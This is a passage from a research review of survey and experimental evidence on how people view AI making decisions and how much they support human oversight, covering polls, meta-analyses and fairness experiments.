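Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found evidence that some people doubt AI's ability. In May 2024 they asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers which tasks AI could perform at a human level without subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most AI researchers did not think it necessary for any of the tasks listed. People who hold the public's view might think a therapist without feelings would be a bad therapist, so any objection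 they have to AI in that role would be at least partly about performance.

People may also expect AI to apply the wrong values. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, that is, more inclined to judge an action by its overall consequences. They also found that people distrust utilitarian advisers. Showing that an AI saves more lives overall might not reassure someone who fears it would sacrifice one patient to help five others.

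### Opponents who say evidence would not matter

Another way to separate the two objections is to ask opponents what would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would still object if AI proved beneficial. People who took a moral view of one use also tended to take a moral view of the others, which suggests they were expressing a general attitude to AI rather than judging each use separately.

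Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, describes these opponents as unwilling to change their minds no matter how much good an application did or how little harm. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results, because a majority can come to support automating an occupation as AI improves if people who were undecided or mildly opposed change their minds, even though the committed opponents do not.

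However, participants were answering a hypothetical question, and people are not always good at predicting how they will react to evidence. Some might choose an AI doctor if they saw that it was much more likely to save their child. Saying "nothing would change my mind" is also a way to express strong disapproval.

What looks like a disagreement about values can also come from different estimates of danger. In one of the five survey experiments in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), 400 Americans rated how comfortable they were with AI diagnosing diseases and controlling cars. More conservative participants were slightly less comfortable with both. The difference almost disappeared when Castelo and Ward accounted for how risky each person thought the AI was. They conclude that conservatives are warier of AI because they see more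 risk in it. But the questions about comfort and risk are closely related, so the answers to both may partly reflect the same attitude.

### Capability and the need for personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain why people prefer AI in some studies and humans in others. It combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people prefer AI only when they think both that AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need personal treatment.

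To test this, the researchers compared 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT Sloan, they did not have the original participants' views on both conditions, so a group of coders rated each decision for AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment. The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and by convention treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. People preferred AI by 0.27 where both conditions held and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere.

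The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks this down further. The table gives the averages after the researchers removed eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| AI more capable than humans? | Personal treatment needed? | Average preference (d) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 106 |
| No | No | −0.47 | 92 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 27 |
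| No | Yes | −0.36 | 181 |

In tasks that did not need personal treatment, people preferred AI if it seemed more capable than a human, and a human otherwise. In tasks that did need personal treatment, they preferred a human by about the same amount whether or not AI seemed more capable. People therefore seem to object to AI's ability in impersonal tasks, but to AI deciding at all when a task needs personal treatment.

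But people who want personal treatment may object to AI only because they doubt it can provide that treatment. Uniqueness neglect, for example, is a doubt about AI's ability to account for what is unique about a person, and resistance to medical AI disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the care as personalised. People may accept AI even for tasks that need personal treatment if they believe it treats them as individuals. The meta-analysis cannot test this, because it classifies tasks by whether they need personal treatment, not by whether AI provides it.

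The researchers also had 13 coders rate how emotional each decision was. Emotion made no clear difference among decisions with similar capability ratings. Where AI seemed more capable, people had no significant preference either way, even for emotional decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the strong objections to AI therapists and childcare workers, unless people accept AI for individual emotional decisions but not for a whole job built on a relationship.

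The studies behind these averages disagree a lot. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed more capable, the researchers estimate that some studies would find a preference for humans. Among studies of personal tasks at which AI seemed less capable, they also found signs of possible publication bias, meaning that journals may have been more likely to publish certain results.

The meta-analysis includes many of the experiments described so far, such as those by Lee, Dietvorst and colleagues, and Bigman and Gray, so it is not independent of them. All the studies it lists date from 2022 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about how people view today's chatbots.

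A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a smaller average preference for humans, at 0.21. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Their findings are consistent with principled objections in particular areas, but not with a strong, uniform dislike of AI.

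Job security also matters. The *Psychological Bulletin* researchers found a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment. One of them, Jackson Lu, told MIT that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. These people may neither doubt AI's ability nor have a view on whether a machine should decide.

### Changing what people believe about AI

If doubts about AI's ability drive people's decisions, correcting those doubts should change the decisions. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this on employers. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they surveyed licensed tax advisers in Germany, using more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register.

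The advisers estimated what percentage of the core work in four occupations could be automated. Brüll and colleagues then showed some of them how their answers compared with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. A control group saw only their own answers.

The advisers had underestimated how much work could be automated, even for clerks, whose bookkeeping and payroll tasks are among the most routine office work and already had software to do them. Advisers who saw the official figures raised their estimates, mostly for clerks and assistants, and less for auditors and for advisers like themselves.

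The information also made advisers more open to adopting AI and more likely to plan training. They expected higher revenue and profits. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, and their job advertisements showed no change in vacancies.

Correcting a belief about AI's ability can therefore make people more interested in using it without making them want to replace anyone. But the advisers did not necessarily object to replacement on principle. Qualified staff were already scarce, and employers expected clerks to serve more clients with AI's help. The official figures also measured whether a machine could technically do a task, not whether it would do the task better than a person.

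The wording of a text about AI seems to matter less than its content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Each text had two versions that covered the same material. One used human-like language, such as saying that models "think" and make decisions, while the other referred to "mechanisms". A fifth group read articles warning of AI's dangers.

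Before and after reading, the 815 people in the final sample answered questions about AI's ability, such as whether it would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and about whether they would prefer an AI to a human in those roles. Human-like language had little or no effect on their views, but the warnings had a substantial effect. A single text that uses words such as "think" may therefore do less to make the public overestimate AI than some people fear, though Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure could matter more.

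Wording affected ratings in Langer and colleagues' experiments on labels, but those participants had little other information. Hou and colleagues gave people several articles and excluded anyone who did poorly on a reading test.

### What should happen as AI improves

If people mainly doubt AI's ability, support for letting it make decisions should rise as it improves, and rise fastest where its results are easy to check. If they object to AI deciding at all, support should stay low in the same areas however good AI becomes. Both patterns could occur at once, with AI taking over more office and technical work while clergy and judges remain human.

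Improvements in AI can change people's minds only if they notice them. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine over the doctor when they saw the two success rates side by side and the machine's was higher, but patients rarely get such a comparison. Their situation is more often like that of the participants who read about only one decision-maker, for whom a better record made no clear difference. Acceptance of AI could therefore lag well behind its performance, even among people who have no objection in principle to AI making decisions.

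People's principles can also change, and Friis and Riley asked about an imaginary AI only once, so they cannot show whether people who find an AI childcare worker repugnant today would still feel that way after years of living with capable machines. Repeating the survey would help. It would also help to find out how people weigh a principle against better results, since many of those who chose the doctor when success rates were equal would probably have chosen the AI if its success rate had been 95%.

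An experiment registered in May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, is designed to measure that trade-off. It will survey about 1,500 American adults on how much better AI would have to be before they accepted it, with and without human oversight. It will also ask about concerns including dignity, accountability and whether the way a decision is reached matters apart from its result. It has no published findings yet.

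## What surveys find about support for human oversight

People who doubt AI's ability and people who object to AI deciding at all can both support human oversight, and most opinion polls count them together. Nearly every recent American poll finds that a majority wants people to keep control of AI. But pollsters ask about different kinds of control, such as a manager who makes the final decision on a job application, a clerk whom benefits claimants can ask to see, or a switch that shuts down a dangerous system. Support ranges from about a quarter to well over four-fifths, depending on the kind of control and the question's wording.

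### Decisions about individuals

Researchers led by a Rutgers University team surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 for the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of national surveys. They asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision.

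The other nine-tenths include the 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, who wanted no AI involved at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring while a person made the final decision, and 26% would allow this for parole. More people rejected AI in hiring altogether than accepted it as an assistant, although Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, describes people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" as long as it does not make the final decision.

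Far fewer people rejected AI altogether in the Swiss survey by Michel and Siegrist, where 18% wanted no AI in selecting a job candidate and 24% wanted none in court judgments. The gap may reflect the different answer formats as well as the different countries. Swiss respondents used a slider, and anyone who moved it even slightly towards AI counted as accepting some. American respondents considered specific roles for AI, and "assisting with parole decisions" may sound like a bigger step than a small movement on a slider.

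The Rutgers figures come from an opt-in online sample, whose respondents may view AI more favorably than the country as a whole. But the gap between the few who would give AI the final say and the many who want no AI is too large for the sampling to explain.

Most Americans also reject AI as a boss. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026. In the poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, and 15% said they would be willing. In Lee's experiment, by contrast, people considered an algorithm's shift schedule almost as fair as a manager's. But Lee's participants judged one schedule that someone else had received, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to imagine working for a program every day, perhaps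 with no manager to talk to when a child fell ill.

The same poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The question did not specify whether an officer would approve each target. Opponents may have objected to AI suggesting targets at all, or only to AI choosing them without human approval. These two objections would lead to different rules.

### Medical care

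In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults from its randomly recruited panel whether they would accept AI with human review, accept it without review or reject it for each of several medical tasks. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 52% would accept AI translating health information if a person reviewed it, 26% would accept it without review and 12% opposed its use. Around half or more would accept human-reviewed AI for analysing scans and laboratory results or for explaining medical information. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let AI decide by itself.

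Survey responses about translation suggest that people want a human check even on tasks they think AI does well. Translation topped YouGov's 2025 list of tasks at which Americans expected AI to outperform professionals. But for text about health, twice as many wanted a person to review AI's translation as would accept it without review. A mistranslated dose can injure a patient, so this is consistent with evidence that people want more human involvement where mistakes are serious.

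Quinnipiac asked people whose information they would want to rely on if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans.

| Preferred source of information about a scan | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Both AI and a human | 81% |
| A human only | 14% |
| AI only | 3% |

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign that people do not trust AI. But the question compared the AI's accuracy only with a human's, not with that of the two working together. A patient might reasonably expect a second reader to catch some of the AI's mistakes, and the question gave no drawback to choosing both. Only the 14% who wanted a human alone clearly preferred the less accurate option. Bigman and Gray found a similar split when they offered people a doctor, a computer or a doctor advised by the computer.

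Pew also asked how people would feel if their own healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. In June 2026, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% were unsure. "Relied on" could describe a doctor who reads the AI's report critically or one who simply follows it, so some of the 60% might accept AI if a doctor properly reviewed its work.

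Who does the reviewing may also matter. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies or the government handle AI in healthcare, while only a quarter felt that way about doctors. This may be one reason for the strong opposition to AI in insurance decisions, where the human reviewer would probably work for the insurer.

Some forms of oversight depend on disclosure, because patients who don't know that AI read their scan can't ask a doctor to check it. Most people want to be told. The Pew Research Center reports that 72% of respondents in the June survey called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. The share who wanted to be told rose to 81% for analysing scans and making diagnoses, and most people feel they have too little say over such uses, according to *Patients want a say over AI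 in their care* from Becker's Physician Leadership. Rutgers found that 76% or 77% wanted disclosure when AI evaluates workers, job applicants or students or makes decisions about customers, while fewer than 6% disagreed.

### A right to a human

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults whether they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. More than 73% did, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and extended to daily AI users and people with the most positive views of AI.

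The researchers were surprised to find this among daily users, but using AI is compatible with wanting a right to a human, since the right does not stop anyone from using AI. Someone might let a chatbot help them fill in a benefits form and still want to speak to an official if the office gets their rent wrong. People who want no AI in such decisions can support the right too, because it would let them avoid AI themselves. So the right can attract a larger majority than any particular role for AI does.

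The figure doesn't measure how many people would use the right, because many people support a right of appeal that they never expect to need. It also doesn't show what power the human would have. A clerk who cannot change the system's decision would satisfy a right to "interact with" a human without giving the claimant any real oversight.

Many people also want more control over AI outside public services. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that about six in ten of Pew's 5,023 respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were unsure. Nearly three-quarters were still willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

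### Control of AI as a whole

Polls about "human control" of AI in general produce some of the highest figures. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many wanted the government to protect US workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, so people were not calling everything important.

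This kind of control is very different from having a caseworker read a file. The poll appeared in October 2026, during public debate about whether powerful AI models could escape human control and harm people. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, mentioned the *Terminator* films, though he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone could want the government to prevent AI from escaping human control and harming people, yet not object to AI deciding small insurance claims by itself.

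Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or pause, but fewer want them to stop. In September 2026, another Quinnipiac University Poll with the same title offered four options for the pace of development. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to pause development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

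The answer options in a survey can inflate the share of people counted as concerned about losing human oversight of AI. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in 2025 were concerned about this. The options were extremely (31%), very (27%), somewhat (27%) and not at all concerned (10%), so people who were only slightly uneasy had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and no concern. Counting only those who were very or extremely concerned gives 58%.

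### Agreeing with a statement and choosing a policy

The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel in June 2026. The headline finding of its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The table shows the answers to this and ten other questions.

| Question | For the control or oversight option | Against it, or for the alternative |
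|---|---|---|
| *Agree or disagree with a statement* | | |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| Losing control is a serious risk and Congress should address it | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
| *Choose between two approaches* | | |
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
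| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| *Support or oppose, after reading both sides' arguments* | | |
| Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
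| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The three statements received 84% agreement on average, while support for oversight averaged 67% on the other eight questions. Part of the gap probably comes from acquiescence bias. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read because agreeing is polite, takes less thought or seems to be what the pollster wants. A bare statement also gives respondents no reason to disagree.

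A pollster can measure this bias by showing half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build powerful AI without an off switch. If 86% agreed with the first statement and 25% with the second, the total would be 111%, so at least 11% of people would probably agree with whichever statement they were shown. The institute did not test its off-switch statement this way, so the size of the bias in its 86% is unknown.

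Agreement bias cannot explain the whole gap, because the questions also concern different policies. A voter may want an off switch but distrust a federal agency to test AI models. The closest match to the three statements is the choice between required safeguards and no regulation, because the safeguards included preventing AI from evading human control. Support for the safeguards was 78%, only four to eight points lower than support for the three statements.

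However, the wording of that choice in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) mentioned no drawbacks to safeguards, even though the institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation together with the counterargument. The alternative was also extreme, with no requirements for AI systems and users taking all the blame for illegal activity. Support for the stricter option fell to 65% when the alternative was voluntary review and to 62% when it was standards set by companies.

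One of the agree/disagree statements also included the premise that there is "a serious risk of losing control" before the question of whether Congress should address it. Someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to prepare for it cannot answer accurately.

The alternative offered had an even clearer effect when the institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but 21% did when the other option was required safeguards. The institute reasonably concludes that voters were objecting to having no rules more than they were asking for a ban.

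Other evidence suggests that most people would still favor human oversight without agreement bias, though the majority would be smaller. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults whether generative AI systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision". People who agree out of habit would make support for supervision look weaker on this question, yet only 22% agreed, while 53% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The question is about AI's ability rather than who should decide, but most people who doubt that AI can manage unsupervised presumably want someone to supervise it.

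### Whether governments regulate AI too little

Most Americans also think the government regulates AI too little, though the size of the majority again depends on which answers people can choose from. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked a random sample of adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. 68% said too little and 8% said too much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough.

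A 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project across all 50 states found much less support. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far. But about a third chose "not sure", compared with 1% in the Annenberg survey. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% expected too little regulation. The project was asking people to predict what the government would do, which is harder than judging what it has done.

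People who agree that AI should be regulated disagree about who should do it. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI over rapid development to keep the United States ahead of countries such as China. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who chose government were split among three options. That 61% is close to the 62% who preferred government-led standards when the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between only government and companies.

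### Parties, age and experience with AI

The Annenberg survey shows how opinion on regulation varies between groups. The researchers interviewed mostly the same people twice, a few months apart. They classed people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month as heavy users, and those who had used it less often as light users.

| Group | Government has done too little, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little, June–July 2026 |
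|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 67% | 71% |
| Light users | 70% | 70% |
| Heavy users | 60% | 63% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in the summer, but other polls find much smaller gaps. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and the parties were also five points apart on the AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch. The 22-point gap may be larger because saying in 2026 that "the government" has done too little means criticising a Republican administration, which some Republicans may be reluctant to do even if they want stricter rules in general.

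Partisan views of AI have also changed quickly. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Confidence among all adults stayed at about 46%, and majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation. These results suggest that trust in AI follows national politics more closely than support for oversight does.

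Heavy users were somewhat less likely than others to want more regulation, but nearly two-thirds of them still did. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Familiarity with AI therefore seems to reduce demand for oversight only slightly, if at all.

Daily users also don't seem to know much more about AI than adults overall. Although 82% of them told Rutgers that they understood the basics, they correctly judged an average of 49% of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% among all adults.

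Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Young voters were also less likely to want an off switch (74%, compared with 86% of all voters). But the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over, and Eom and colleagues found that adults aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see AI as a serious risk to society.

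The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from an opt-in panel, so its youngest respondents may be unusual for their age. The other polls included non-voters. In the Annenberg survey, support for more regulation barely differed by age, at 74% among adults under 30 and 70% among those aged 65 and over. These results give little reason to assume that support for oversight will fade as younger people who grew up with AI replace older ones.

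Comfort with AI in medicine varies by income and sex. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 43% of people with higher incomes were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes. Among men, 36% were comfortable, compared with 24% of women.

### Changes over time

AI has become much more common, but people are not asking for less control over it. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

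Pew has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% that year to 50% in June 2025, and was 52% a year later (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Support for regulation has grown slightly, if at all. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The three-point rise in the Annenberg survey could be due to chance. More than two-thirds already want more regulation, which leaves less room for growth.

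In healthcare, the trends conflict. HealthDay News' *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that in polls for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of Americans open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. But the share who told Pew they would be uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI was 60% in 2026, the same as in the Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023). Discomfort could have fallen after 2023 and then risen again, or people may have become less enthusiastic about AI in hospitals in general while feeling much the same about its use in their own diagnosis.

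### Other countries

Most polls with detailed questions about whether humans should have the final say, or whether people should have a right to deal with a human, come from the United States. International surveys more often ask how people feel about AI and whom they trust to regulate it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 79% thought products and services that use AI should have to disclose it, according to Stanford HAI.

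On average, 54% of people in the Ipsos survey trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, but 39% in Great Britain, 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. A country's level of trust does not show how much oversight its people want. Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, though less than a third trust it to do so responsibly. Singaporeans who trust their government may want strict rules or be content with the existing ones.

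Even the American figure is uncertain. When Pew asked in spring 2025 whether people trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% of Americans did and 47% did not. Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly", and its figure differed by 13 points. Changing a single word or using a different sample can change a country's result.

In an international survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% of respondents thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% thought it more important to protect industries through regulation. This result does not show that most people oppose regulation in general, because protecting an industry from competition is a different aim from having a doctor check a diagnosis. Many people would want both medical advances and a doctor's review.

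Trust in AI itself also varies widely between countries. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53% of employees trusted AI at work. In most of North America and Europe, the figure was between 40% and 48%. It was much higher in India, China and Nigeria, though Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people want in countries where AI is more popular and more widely used at work.

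In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. This agrees with American polls, although the report is partly advocacy, since it also makes recommendations to politicians. The Swiss and Japanese studies described earlier are better evidence of who people think should decide individual cases.

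### What people would give up for oversight

These surveys do not show how much people would give up for human oversight. A right to see an official might mean waiting three weeks for a benefits decision that AI could make the same day. A rule that a radiologist must check every scan might mean higher bills or fewer scans. Someone could accept a ten-minute wait for a human but refuse a three-week one, and a poll that doesn't mention the wait would not show this difference.

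In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% said they would not. But in the AP-NORC poll a week later, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. People who think this probably see slower development as a benefit, so their support for the standards is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for them.

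Many people may not expect oversight to cost them anything, because they doubt that AI will save them money. In Pew's survey on healthcare, 26% thought AI would make costs worse and only 19% thought it would make them better. Support for oversight could weaken if people came to see AI as a cheaper way to get care, or if their insurer charged extra for a doctor's review.

People can also agree strongly with a statement in a poll but care little about the subject. In a mid-2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported by Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who want an off switch may still care more about rent or food prices, so a politician could conclude that they want AI under control but will not base their votes on it.

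To learn how much people value oversight, a pollster would have to ask about a specific wait, fee or number of extra mistakes, and vary that figure between respondents, as researchers do in experiments on the human role.

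## What experiments find when the human role is varied

Experiments that vary the human's role suggest that people see a decision process as fairest when a human examines every case with AI's help, and that occasional human checks add much less. A hearing, an explanation or a chance to appeal can also make an AI decision seem fairer. In one study, appeals had a clear effect, but the researchers detected no effect from human oversight.

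### Four levels of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied the human role in three kinds of government decision. In one, a police officer predicts which parts of a city face the highest risk of violent crime. In another, a school admissions board predicts whether applicants will graduate. In the third, an immigration officer predicts where refugees are likely to find work, in order to match them with a place to live.

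The researchers recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read all three scenarios in random order, with the same level of human involvement in each, and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Nobody learned how any case turned out. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who does what | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
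| Human only: officials analyse each case and decide | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| High involvement: officials see the algorithm's estimate but always do their own analysis before deciding | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement: officials usually rely on the estimate alone and analyse only some cases themselves | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine only: the algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

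High human involvement scored highest in every scenario, but the differences were small. The highest and lowest overall averages were just over half a point apart, and even the machine scored above the midpoint of the scale.

Averaged over the three scenarios, low human involvement was enough to bring perceived fairness back to the level of an all-human process. The difference between the two scores, 4.84 and 4.89, could easily be due to chance. In the school admissions scenario, however, low involvement scored clearly below the all-human process, and the gap closed only when the board analyzed every application itself.

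In the policing scenario, participants found the officer no fairer than the machine, so there was no lost fairness for human involvement to restore. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had lowered trust in officers. The admissions board may have scored well partly because it was a group, while the other two scenarios each had a single official.

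Low human involvement was also less effective than the overall result suggests. It scored only 0.20 points above the machine, and when policing and refugee placement are analyzed separately, the difference in each could be due to chance. It matched the all-human process partly because that process also scored only slightly above the machine.

Officials had the same power to overrule the algorithm under high and low involvement. The two conditions differed only in how often officials analysed a case themselves, and this changed the average rating by 0.36 points. People therefore seem to care whether officials do the work, as well as whether they have the final say.

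High human involvement had an advantage partly because participants expected it to produce more accurate predictions. They rated its accuracy at 5.20 on another seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the human alone and 4.83 for the machine alone. The ratings for the human alone and the machine alone did not differ significantly, so a belief that machines make more mistakes cannot explain why participants found the machine less fair than the human.

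This looks like an objection to AI deciding at all, but uniqueness neglect may also play a part. Participants could expect that an algorithm will be accurate on average and that it will still misjudge an unusual applicant.

High involvement also saves no human work, since officials repeat the analysis in every case, but the scenarios mentioned no extra cost or delay.

### A loan study that found no effect of oversight

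Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested human oversight together with explanations and appeals in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read about someone whose online application for a bank loan was rejected after a few hours. Some read that an algorithm handled applications by itself, and others read that a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever the algorithm had low confidence in it.

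The researchers measured procedural fairness by averaging answers to seven questions, such as whether the process was consistent and free of bias. Oversight made no detectable difference to this average or to any of the seven answers. If anything, participants thought adding an employee made the process slightly less consistent and more biased.

In their comments, however, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement when asked what would make the process fairer, including some who had read that an employee checked uncertain cases. Thirteen said a human should always make the final decision. But 47 mentioned speed as an advantage of leaving humans out. The average may therefore hide a difference between people who wanted a human and people who saw one as a source of delay or prejudice.

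Differences in stakes probably do not explain why this result differs from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's. Yurrita and colleagues told some participants that Kim wanted to buy a house and others that the loan was for a holiday. Participants recognised that the house mattered more, but oversight had no detectable effect in either case.

Sample size is a better explanation. The researchers divided 267 people among 24 versions of the story and designed the study to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The employee who checks only uncertain cases is most like the human with low involvement in the government scenarios, whose advantage over the machine was about 0.13 standard deviations. The loan study would probably have missed an effect that small.

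A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true effect of oversight on the loan decision was between about −0.25 and 0.25 standard deviations. That range includes the small benefit of low involvement but not the benefit of high involvement, which was about 0.36 standard deviations compared with the machine. So the two studies are compatible if occasional checks help only a little.

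In a Bayesian analysis, Yurrita and colleagues also found that their data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. This is moderate evidence against a sizeable effect but weaker evidence against a very small one, because the ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers allow for.

Participants may also have assumed that no employee had seen Kim's file, because nobody would have checked it if the algorithm was confident about the rejection. Unlike participants in the government scenarios, they all knew that Kim had been rejected, which may have affected how they judged the procedure.

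### Checking a decision and making one

The number of cases a human examines may matter less than whether the human seems to make the decision. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which having a person supervise every decision an algorithm made did not detectably improve perceived fairness either. In the government scenarios with high human involvement, by contrast, officials made the decision themselves and used the algorithm as an extra source of information.

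Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may class a decision-maker as either human or not human. If so, people would still class an algorithm's decision as not human when a human checks it, and a human's decision as human when an algorithm advises. Other results fit this idea. The public employees in Nagtegaal's study did not mind a manager using an algorithm for complex decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study of 600 people by Simmons, which found no difference in perceived fairness between judges who set bail with and without a computer program's help.

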